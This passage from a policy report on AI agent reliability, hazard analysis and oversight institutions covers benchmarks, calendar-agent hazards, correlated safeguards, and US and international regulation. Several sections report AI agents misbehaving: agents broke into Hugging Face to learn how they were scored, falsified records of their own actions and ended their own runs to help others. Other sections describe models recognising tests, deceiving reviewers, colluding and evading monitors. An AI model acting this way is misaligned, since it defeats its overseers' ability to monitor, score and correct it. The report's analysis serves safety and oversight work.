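Other benchmarks show similar gaps. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents scored half to two-thirds lower when they had to succeed on all three attempts rather than at least one. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that of 24 tasks completed at least once in five runs, only 12 were completed in all five.

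Agents also do worse when they have to respect limits. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested them on 555 tasks involving customer records, including 165 that prohibited the agent from doing something. Every model scored 8.8 to 20 percentage points lower on those 165 tasks, and the models broke at least one limit in roughly 5% to 15% of them.

Results from short tasks may not carry over to long ones. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks, over 23,392 runs. Scores, which included partial credit, fell from 0.90 on software tasks that take a person five minutes or less to 0.44 on those that take two hours or more. On document processing, they barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Giving agents a memory of earlier steps didn't help any of the ten models on long tasks.

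METR summarises the effect of task length as a "time horizon", the length, in human working time, at which an agent has a 50% or an 80% chance of success. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates this by fitting a curve to the agent's results. An employer who needs a 99% success rate can't use either figure, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

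In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. They also reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, while overall reliability improved only slightly. Most models coped well with broken tools, but some did worse when the same request was worded differently. Newer models judged their own chances of success better and broke fewer rules. Developers have released stronger models since, so these accuracy and reliability figures are out of date, but Li and colleagues also found a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time when they tested newer models.

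These figures are most useful to planners for deciding how much freedom to give an agent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

### A hazard analysis of a calendar agent

A failure rate covers only the failures someone thought to count. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, including ways that have not happened yet.

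*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves clashes in an office calendar, using tools that list events, change an event and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a meeting with Bob. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in an email to colleagues.

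#### Looking for parts that fail

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst lists how each part of a system could fail, why, and what would follow, then ranks the failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are. For the calendar agent, the calendar tool might time out, so the meeting never moves, or the address book might be outdated, so a colleague never hears about the change. The remedies are to retry the request and check the addresses.

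An analyst can use FMEA to find ordinary faults with little effort. But in the example, all three tools worked, and the leak happened because private information from one tool ended up in an email sent by another. An analyst who examined the tools one at a time could easily miss this. Pan and colleagues extend FMEA to cover the connections between parts, along with an agent's memory and permissions, which would give the analyst a better chance of finding such a leak.

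#### Looking for unsafe actions

Nancy Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from the harm instead. Doshi and colleagues adapt it to agents. The analyst first lists the people affected and what each could lose. The user could lose their privacy, and colleagues could miss a change that affects them. The analyst then takes each action the agent can perform and considers how it could cause one of those losses. STPA provides four standard possibilities, which for the email action give:

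| How the action could be unsafe | Possible loss |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't send an email | Bob turns up at the wrong time |
| The agent sends one that it shouldn't | Bob learns about the user's medical treatment |
| The agent sends it too late | Bob has already travelled to the meeting |
| The agent stops too soon | Only some of the people invited hear about the change |

The second row is the leak, and the analyst finds it without assuming that anything is broken.

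Engineers then turn each unsafe action into a requirement, such as keeping private information out of notices unless the user agrees, and turn the requirement into a rule that software can enforce. In this case, a program outside the agent blocks any email that would reveal an event's details to someone who isn't attending. Another rule makes the agent email every attendee after each change. Because the agent doesn't apply these rules itself, it can't get around them by arguing.

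Doshi and colleagues checked the rules on a simplified mathematical model of the agent. The checking software quickly found leaks when the model had no rules. After the rules were added, it found none in the sequences it searched, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The researchers had not yet built the program for a working agent. The rules also depend on correct labels, so an appointment wrongly marked as public could still leak.

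#### When the stop command comes too late

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent inside a typical frontier AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They assumed the company monitors the agent, restricts its access and has people review its code.

One hazard is a stop command that works but arrives too late. The public documents describe a monitoring delay of about 30 minutes, during which an agent that acts every five seconds would take 360 actions. Testing the stop command would not reveal this problem, because the command itself isn't faulty.

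A related method for studying how normal work can gradually weaken a system revealed other hazards. Staff may grant one exception after another. A new model may arrive while the monitor is still tuned to the old one. Reviewers tend to read the agent's explanation before its code, so they may check whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether the code is safe.

The published safety frameworks also had an organisational gap, because they named somebody who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could restrict it. A company may have given somebody the power to restrict deployment internally, but outsiders can't tell.

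Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they list possible hazards without saying how likely each one is. They want companies to report figures that would show whether safeguards are weakening, such as the time from an alert to a response and the number and age of exceptions. Summaries could be public, while only an auditor would see the details. A legislature could require such reports now.

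### Why a reliable system can still be unsafe

A calendar agent that reveals the user's reasons in every email is consistent but unsafe, because somebody specified the wrong function or left out a requirement. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its users don't share. A very reliable agent with harmful goals would be more dangerous than one that kept making mistakes.

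Measured failure rates are also misleading if a system behaves differently under test. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of real tasks, recognises 90% of tests, and always follows the rule when it recognises a test. It will break the rule in about 10 of 10,000 tests, which suggests a failure rate of 0.1%. Running a million tests would give about the same rate, making the testers more confident in a wrong estimate.

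*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives an example of an entry in a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The component is the model's alignment training, and the failure is that the model learns to deceive its reviewers. The severity is catastrophic, the likelihood is low but above zero, and the chance of detection is extremely low. Engineers can see from this entry that the danger deserves attention, but they can't get a numerical probability from it.

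Engineers can still limit the damage such a model could do. An agent without a password for the payment system can't easily send money, whatever its goals. But capable models sometimes get past their restrictions, as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did, so engineers need to test access limits as well.

### Safeguards that fail together

If no safeguard is good enough alone, a developer can use several. Suppose three safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are independent, all three miss only one dangerous action in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

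Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three at once:

1. The shared cause occurs in 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of cases, or one in 100.
2. In the other 99%, each safeguard fails independently about one time in 11, which keeps its total failure rate at one in ten.
3. All three then fail independently in about 0.00074 of all cases.
4. The total is 0.01 + 0.00074 = 0.01074, or about one in 93.

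A small overlap therefore makes the combination almost 11 times worse.

| Share of failures with a common cause | All three safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 time in 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 507 |
| 5% | 1 in 170 |
| 10% | 1 in 93 |
| 50% | 1 in 20 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

With a 10% overlap, adding a fourth safeguard that shares the same weakness lowers the chance of failure only from one in 93 to one in 99. Halving the overlap instead lowers it to one in 170. Developers may therefore gain more from making their safeguards less alike than from adding another.

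Common causes of failure are easy to create by accident. If the agent and its monitor run on the same model, the same instruction may fool both. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and advise against multiplying failure rates unless there is evidence that the failures are independent. In Carlucci and colleagues' example, one set of company policies governs the agent's permissions, the code review and the monitoring, so pressure to work faster can loosen all three in the same month.

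*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether alignment techniques have the same problem. It checks seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, including sudden jumps in capability, early deception, and models that behave well in training but differently elsewhere.

Three of the techniques take relatively few resources to add to current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Dung and Mai judge all three vulnerable to the same five conditions, so a developer that combines them may get much less protection than it would expect from three techniques.

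They see more promise in pairing debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, in which researchers adjust a model's internal activity. They judge that each method covers most of the other's weaknesses, and that only dangerous generalisation from training could make both fail. But nobody had yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

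Their ratings are theoretical judgements and don't measure the size of any overlap, so they can't supply the percentage for the table above. But they give a research funder a reason to support a less effective technique if its failures have different causes from those of other techniques.

### Learning from incidents

Reliability engineers record each failure, find its cause, fix it and then check whether the fix worked. For that check, they need to know how much the system was used, because ten incidents in 1,000 tasks are alarming but ten in a billion may not be.

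Pan and colleagues illustrate this with self-driving cars. Companies testing in California had to report each time a car left autonomous mode and how many miles their cars drove. The records for four companies from December 2017 to November 2019 contain 479 such events. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall slightly, but the drop was too small to distinguish from random variation once the researchers allowed for how unevenly the events occurred. Cruise and Pony AI showed clearer improvement.

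Public reports about AI agents seldom include a comparable measure of use. A regulator that requires incident reports could also ask how many tasks the agents performed, or how many times they used a tool. It could then tell whether a company's incidents fell because its agents got safer or because customers used them less.

### Putting the argument in a safety case

A safety case combines these results into one argument. For the calendar agent, the main claim might be that it will not reveal private appointments to colleagues. The argument would be that a separate program checks every email. The evidence would include the hazard analysis, tests of that program, and records of how often staff label appointments wrongly. The case would also list changes that would invalidate it, such as a new email tool.

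A developer can argue that a system cannot cause a certain harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. Only the last argument depends directly on alignment. Developers can make the first two today for some systems, although they become harder to defend as models grow more capable.

Writing a safety case can turn into a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. An AI developer that needs a safety case to release a product faces a similar temptation to assume the product is safe. It helps to have a separate team attack the safety case and to let that team delay the release.

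### Who does what in the analysis

Engineers can't do a hazard analysis alone, because it begins with what people could lose. The calendar example would need at least these contributions:

| Step | People | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| List the possible losses | Affected people and domain experts | An employee explains that even an appointment's title can be sensitive |
| Identify legal duties | Lawyers | Which disclosures are unlawful, and who would be liable |
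| Find unsafe actions | Engineers and domain experts | What the agent can do, and how offices really change meetings |
| Test assumptions about users | Social scientists | Whether people read a confirmation request or just click "yes" |
| Set an acceptable failure rate | Managers or regulators, after hearing from the others | How many leaks would justify switching the agent off |
| Build and test safeguards | Engineers | The program that checks emails |
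| Investigate incidents | Everyone above | What happened, whom it hurt and what to change |

Affected people are most useful at the start. If they first see the agent after engineers have built it, they can complain about the emails but will find it harder to change the agent's purpose. In United Nations University's *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately*, Tshilidzi Marwala (2026) recommends a similar order, in which policymakers settle the trade-offs before legislators draft a law, and engineers learn which legal rights a system must respect before they design its controls.

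### Does a technical focus miss the real causes?

Some critics think governments have defined AI safety too narrowly. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger argued this in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, written shortly before the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The UK government was then recruiting AI researchers at what it called "start-up speed".

Vallor and Luger give examples of technical experts who overlooked some groups of people. Car designers used crash-test dummies modelled on the average man, which left women less protected. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, were less accurate on darker skin, and during the COVID-19 pandemic they missed dangerously low oxygen levels. Vallor and Luger add that no engineer has special authority to decide which harms are "significant" or whose values an AI system should follow.

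The usual objection to a broad remit is that it can weaken an institute's technical work. Getting round a leading model's safeguards takes specialists, and an institute that must also study employment, copyright and discrimination will have fewer of them available. The UK government took this view in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

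The institute has since produced some of the most useful tests of frontier models, which supports the case for specialising. But there is no similar institute with a broad remit for comparison, and Vallor and Luger's examples don't measure how well mixed teams perform either. The two positions can also be reconciled, because an institute can keep a short list of risks and still bring in other experts for the steps that need them. Carlucci and colleagues used engineering methods and found an institutional problem, the lack of authority to restrict an agent.

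#### What made a mixed effort fail

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A single faulty sensor could cause the plane's flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds, but the crews faced several alarms at once. Boeing had also given the software more power over the aircraft during development, and some of the government staff reviewing the design didn't know about the change.

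Boeing and its regulator employed engineers, pilots and lawyers, but knowledge about how pilots behave and about the changed design didn't reach the people who needed it in time to alter the result. An AI company could repeat the mistake by replacing a model without telling the people who wrote the hazard analysis. To avoid this, everyone can work from the same list of hazards, with a named person responsible for each hazard and a rule that any major change requires reviewing the list again.

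### Technical staff in government

A regulator needs enough technical staff to notice when a developer's analysis is wrong, but governments have trouble hiring them. According to Stanford University's 2023 AI Index, about 65% of new AI PhDs in North America took jobs in industry in 2021, and fewer than 1% went into government. Specialists remain scarce where governments need them most. Khan found a shortage of frontier AI auditors, and IFP found a shortage of people who work on verifying chip use.

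A government can build such a team quickly if it treats recruitment as urgent, as the UK did. The UK taskforce that Vallor and Luger criticised in 2023 grew into the AI Security Institute. Such a team also needs more than expertise in AI. After agents in one of the institute's cyber tests acted against real people, the repairs needed were ordinary security engineering.

A government that can't hire many AI researchers can start with people who are easier to find. Safety engineers from aviation or medicine can review a hazard analysis, security engineers can check an agent's permissions, and statisticians can judge whether 20 successful runs are meaningful evidence. They would still need a few AI specialists to explain how a model might recognise a test or find a way past its restrictions.

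## Building the bodies that check and enforce

A government with good engineers can still learn little about a frontier model if the developer decides who sees it. Even when outsiders get access, someone needs the power to act on what they find. In 2026 the US government held back AI models without published rules for doing so, while the independent evaluator METR got extensive access to two leading developers but had no authority over either.

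### What an oversight body needs

An oversight body needs seven things, and most of the work on them can start before the science is finished.

| Part | Case for building it early | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Officials without a suitable law may stretch an old one in an emergency | Thresholds that depend on new measurements |
| Access to models and records | Nobody can recover logs that a developer never kept | Tools for examining a model's internals without making it easier to steal |
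| Secure facilities | Developers will hesitate to share unreleased models that visitors could leak | Nothing |
| Accepted tests | Existing tests already find some weaknesses | Tests for loss of control and hidden objectives |
| Accredited assessors | Training takes years, and trainees need real models to practise on | Accreditation in areas that have no accepted test |
| Sanctions | Penalties for false statements and missing reports need no new test | Penalties for releasing an unsafe model |
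| Appeal | A company may need to challenge a mistaken ban from the first day | Nothing |

Some of this is ordinary administration. METR (2026), for example, sorts the confidential information it receives into six levels, with the lowest public and the highest closed to most of its own staff. Its main concern is leaks through conversation and computer systems. A new regulator could adopt similar rules before it receives its first model.

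An appeal doesn't require new science, but it does require a published standard, because a company can't easily show that officials misjudged its model if it doesn't know what they were looking for.

### How the US government controlled releases in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. It told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order also ruled out a licensing requirement.

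Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw both models from the public until 1 July.

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 at the time. At the government's request, it limited the launch on 26 June to a small group of partners. By 8 July the government had cleared a broad release. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

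The government had still not published the framework when Conner wrote in October. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Most of the known details come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at White House meetings in August:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition.
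- During the review, developers keep the model in a secure environment, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office is in charge.
- Open models are exempt.

The exemption is odd from a safety point of view. Because nobody can recall published weights, a review before release is more valuable for open models than for closed ones.

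#### Was the withdrawal justified?

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the government's decision arbitrary. An Amazon report about a way around the model's safeguards apparently prompted it, but the government had no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. Congress wrote the export control laws for other purposes. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that a compulsory permit system would need either an existing statutory power or a new law, and that courts would quickly block a system that had neither.

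In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have taken it, but he worries that secret rules are easy to abuse. The White House could give one political party early access to a new model and refuse it to the other, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's.

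People who disagree about regulation share this concern. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any control point over model releases will become a political tool for later administrations. It prefers that developers voluntarily share models with the federal testing body CAISI a few weeks before release. Conner instead wants Congress to write clear rules, perhaps including a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

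Experts at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supported the executive order because they thought it began to build institutions that the government would need as AI improves, such as classified tests of cyber capabilities and a process for identifying the models to review. Those tests could be useful under almost any later law. But the events of June support the case for passing the law early. The government needed a power to restrict a model before it had one designed for that purpose, so it acted without a published standard or an appeal procedure suited to AI.

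### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, and OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

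The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and raw written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarises the findings and the limits the investigators had agreed with OpenAI.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many agents were involved? | About 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack |
| Which models were they? | Mostly an internal OpenAI model; GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity |
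| Why did they attack? | The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the evaluation scored them |
| Did they try to deceive people? | Only rarely, as far as the investigators could tell |
| How well did OpenAI's safeguards work? | Out of scope |
| How much did the agents compromise? | Out of scope |
| Will OpenAI's repairs prevent another attack? | Out of scope |
| What happened before 7 July and after 13 July? | Out of scope |

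The date limits excluded much of what happened. According to OpenAI, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and the compromise of its infrastructure continued after 13 July.

The investigation established more than a company statement could have, because people who didn't work for OpenAI read the records. It couldn't determine whether this will happen again, which is what matters most to customers and regulators. The investigators also couldn't run the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and locked away, so they couldn't test how it would behave in slightly different circumstances.

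The investigators also depended on an OpenAI model for their analysis. Three people can't read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they used AI to analyse them, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. In one case, the analysis failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that this was intentional, but a future investigator should be able to use a different developer's model.

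Some agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false outputs, although the ones the investigators saw were easy to notice. The investigators found no case in which an agent had succeeded in changing the original logs. Rules that require developers to keep logs should therefore also require them to store the logs where agents can't alter them.

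Shortly before the investigation, METR had proposed a regular process for such incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log them systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious, or at least review the investigations. The researchers would ask what motives drove the agents and how training produced them. OpenAI's terms allowed only the first question. A public investigator could set its own terms, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does after a plane crash. The board can subpoena records.

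### What Anthropic's redactions left unverifiable

METR had much more time at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for more than eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

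METR estimated that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Readers can check some of the evidence for this estimate. Anthropic combines benchmark results into a single capability index, and METR calculated how much faster scores on the index had risen since October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
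|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress is a doubling, so these figures fall on both sides of it. METR's conclusion also rests on evidence that readers can't see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers.

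Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether the acceleration is likely to continue. METR also acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator might have interpreted it differently, and the public can't compare METR's interpretation with the evidence or with a second evaluator's view.

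A second METR review shows what a public version can leave out. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that a figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it gave readers little idea how close the company was to a factor of 2.

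METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight, because publishing the evidence could make the race more dangerous if it helped competitors speed up. But the company could show the full evidence to a regulator without publishing it. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. METR negotiated a useful right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A law could require such a table in every outside assessment.

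Heavy redaction is avoidable. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for a pilot study of misalignment risks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where marked. METR still needed the companies' consent for the study.

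### Four designs compared

Governments have several ways to make this improvised oversight permanent. The table compares a voluntary institute, an approval system and two published proposals. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is a plan for a US regulator, released in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

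| Design | Who checks | Who pays | Who can stop a release | Technical progress it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State institute without binding powers | Government testers, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | Only the developer | Tests that can find problems |
| Regulator with accredited private verifiers | Government examiners first, joined later by verifiers | Public funds for government work; developers' fees for verifiers | Government, by an emergency order that a court must soon extend | Accepted tests in a risk area before verifiers take over there |
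| Approval before release | A regulator | Taxpayers or application fees | The regulator | Tests that predict behaviour, or safeguards with a known failure rate if developers must prove safety |
| Staged international agreement | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Member governments | A council led by the United States and China, which controls training | Ways to find AI chips and check their use |

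A voluntary institute is the easiest body to start. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that the US standards agency NIST has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI giving it access to major new models before and after release. Testers can tell a developer about a weakness even if no test can prove the model safe. But a developer that dislikes the results can release the model anyway, or stop cooperating.

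Requiring approval before release gives the regulator real power, but it would not cover internal models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. ARI avoids this gap by counting a developer's own use of a model as deployment.

### ARI's phased framework as a worked example

ARI would cover companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework covering five risk areas: biological, nuclear and similar weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

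Examiners would check whether each company follows its framework (compliance assurance) and whether the framework meets federal minimum standards (adequacy assurance). Private verifiers could eventually do most of the compliance checks. The government would always judge adequacy itself, so a company couldn't satisfy the regulator by following a weak framework.

The timetable combines fixed periods with phases that have no dates.

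| Step | When it happens | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one | From the start | The government examines every developer in every risk area |
| Phase two | After an official certifies that enough verifiers exist in a risk area | The government and a verifier chosen by the developer both examine it |
| Phase three | After a further certification for that area | Two verifiers examine it, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government |
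| Regular disclosure | Every quarter | Developers report confidentially on how far AI automates their research |
| Urgent disclosure | Within four business days of discovering a material change | Developers report the change and any safeguards it triggered |
| Emergency order | At once, for 72 hours | The order lapses unless the government asks a court to extend it |
| Expiry | Nine years after enactment | The system ends unless Congress renews it |

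Suppose Congress passed the law on 1 March 2027, with five companies covered and one examination per risk area in each round. In phase one, the government would carry out 25 examinations a round. In phase two, a verifier would repeat each one, bringing the total to 50, but the government would still do 25. Its workload would fall only in phase three, when verifiers would take over most of the 50.

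ARI expects the government to need verifiers because of the volume of work, but it accepts that the market for them may never mature and designed the system to work without one. The government would have to recruit for the full workload from the start and might have to handle it until the law expires on 1 March 2036.

Because each area is certified separately, each can move through the phases as its science matures. Cyber tests are fairly well developed, so private verifiers might start there while testing for loss of control stays with the government for years. ARI says the certifying official must use fixed criteria but leaves them to be set later. They should be as specific as a good technical milestone. Otherwise, companies that prefer private examiners could pressure an official into certifying the market.

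Verifiers also need experience to earn accreditation, but phase one gives them no official work. ARI suggests limited protection from liability at first, while the government is still doing the same examinations. Grants, or practice examinations alongside government staff, would do more to help verifiers gain experience.

#### An emergency order

If examiners found that a model posed an imminent threat, a senior official could halt its use immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court for more time. If it had, the order would stay in force, up to a fixed limit, while the court quickly considered the case. The judge would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

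This is much closer to a proper appeal than what Anthropic had in June. The weak point is the evidence, because a developer's lawyers could attack a test that other scientists haven't accepted. ARI reduces the need for emergency orders by requiring each company's framework to state when the company will stop development or deployment. If the company and the regulator disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, work halts until they resolve the disagreement.

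ARI would also never let the required level of safety fall from one review to the next, which prevents companies from weakening their promises as models improve. But if the first standards demand something expensive that turns out to add little, this rule makes the mistake harder to correct. ARI would let regulators relax technical requirements as the science advances, provided the public is no less safe, but someone would have to measure whether safety had fallen.

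### A staged international agreement

Because national rules don't bind foreign developers, Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until the world can do so safely. They accept that, at the time of writing, neither government was willing to sign it. Their staged version would start with transparency and confidence-building measures, as arms control has often done, and add restrictions as political support grows.

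Under the full agreement, countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no approval. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but people could keep using existing models.

Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility, a limit meant to make hidden training difficult. Sixteen of these chips, running at half their top speed for low-precision arithmetic, would pass the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years. A small secret cluster could therefore carry out some medium-sized runs, but training a banned model on it would be slow.

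Better algorithms would gradually make these thresholds less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the lower threshold could produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper threshold today. The agreement would therefore also restrict some AI research, which its designers call controversial and normally a bad idea.

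Inspectors would need physical access to chips at first, because remote methods aren't ready. The restrictions would end only after much more technical progress. Possible conditions for lifting them include years of success in alignment research, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse.

The agreement would have major drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections could expose secrets, and governments could misuse the power to monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues consider the risk of human extinction worse. Someone who thinks that risk is very small would probably reject the full agreement but might still accept the transparency measures in its early stages.

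### Rules and sanctions for groups of AI agents

Human inspectors can't watch thousands of agents that act within seconds. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes building some of the enforcement into the systems where agents work. It gives three reasons why training each agent to behave well may not be enough: agents may acquire goals their developers didn't intend, may ignore written rules that get in the way of their goals, and may learn to collude even if each behaves well alone.

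Their remedy is a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how the system records and reviews evidence. The rewards and penalties are meant to make following the rules each agent's best choice, even if the agent has no other reason to follow them.

Suppose two pricing agents can each earn an extra $100 a day by colluding. If monitoring software catches them 40% of the time and the fine is $300, each pays an average of $120 a day in fines, so collusion loses money. If the agents find a way to communicate secretly and the detection rate falls to 20%, the average drops to $60, and the same $300 fine no longer makes collusion unprofitable.

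A companion paper, *Institutional AI* (2026), tested the idea in a simulated market where agents could raise their profits by dividing the products between them. It compared a market without rules, one where the instructions only told agents not to collude, and one with active enforcement and a log that nobody could alter unnoticed. Agents colluded less in the market with enforcement than in either of the other two.

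The result is encouraging, particularly the advantage over written instructions. But the experiment covered one kind of misconduct in an artificial market, where collusion is easy to measure. Deployed agents may break rules in ways nobody thought to penalise.

The Hugging Face attack also gives reasons for caution. Some agents ended their own runs to help the others, so the threat of a penalty against one agent might not deter a group. Many also worked hard to mislead the software that scored them, and enforcement software would be a similar target. These systems could supplement an outside regulator, which would need to check that the monitoring still works.

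### How oversight bodies fail

An oversight body can have all seven parts and still work badly. Planners can decide in advance which signs to watch for.

| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by industry | Verifiers chosen by developers keep finding fewer problems than government examiners | A common fund for fees, limits on income from one developer, rotation, and restrictions on changing sides |
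| Political misuse | Officials treat similar models differently without giving reasons | Published criteria and court review |
| Secrecy | Companies can't read the rules, or the public version of a report leaves out what would change its meaning | Publication of the rules, a list of redactions, and full access for the regulator |
| Dependence on the developer | The developer sets the dates and questions of an investigation | A legal right to access and to choose the questions |
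| Loss of expertise | Government staff can no longer reproduce a verifier's results | A permanent share of examinations for government staff |

#### Capture

A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to please the developer that hires it. ARI would send developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator and limit how much of a verifier's income can come from one developer. The limit can't be very strict in such a small market. If there are five developers, a verifier that works equally for all of them gets 20% of its income from each, so it couldn't meet a lower limit without other customers.

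The government would also investigate marked differences between two examinations of the same developer. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board similarly inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies.

#### Secrecy

Some secrecy is necessary, since publishing a cyber test could help attackers or let developers train for it. Hiding which models a rule covers is much harder to justify. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is suing for information about the US release framework, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The administration was still refusing to release information in early November. Requiring publication in the original law would have been faster than a lawsuit.

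Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing model weights should include constitutional protections for speech, even though it's unclear whether weights count as speech.

#### Dependence and lost expertise

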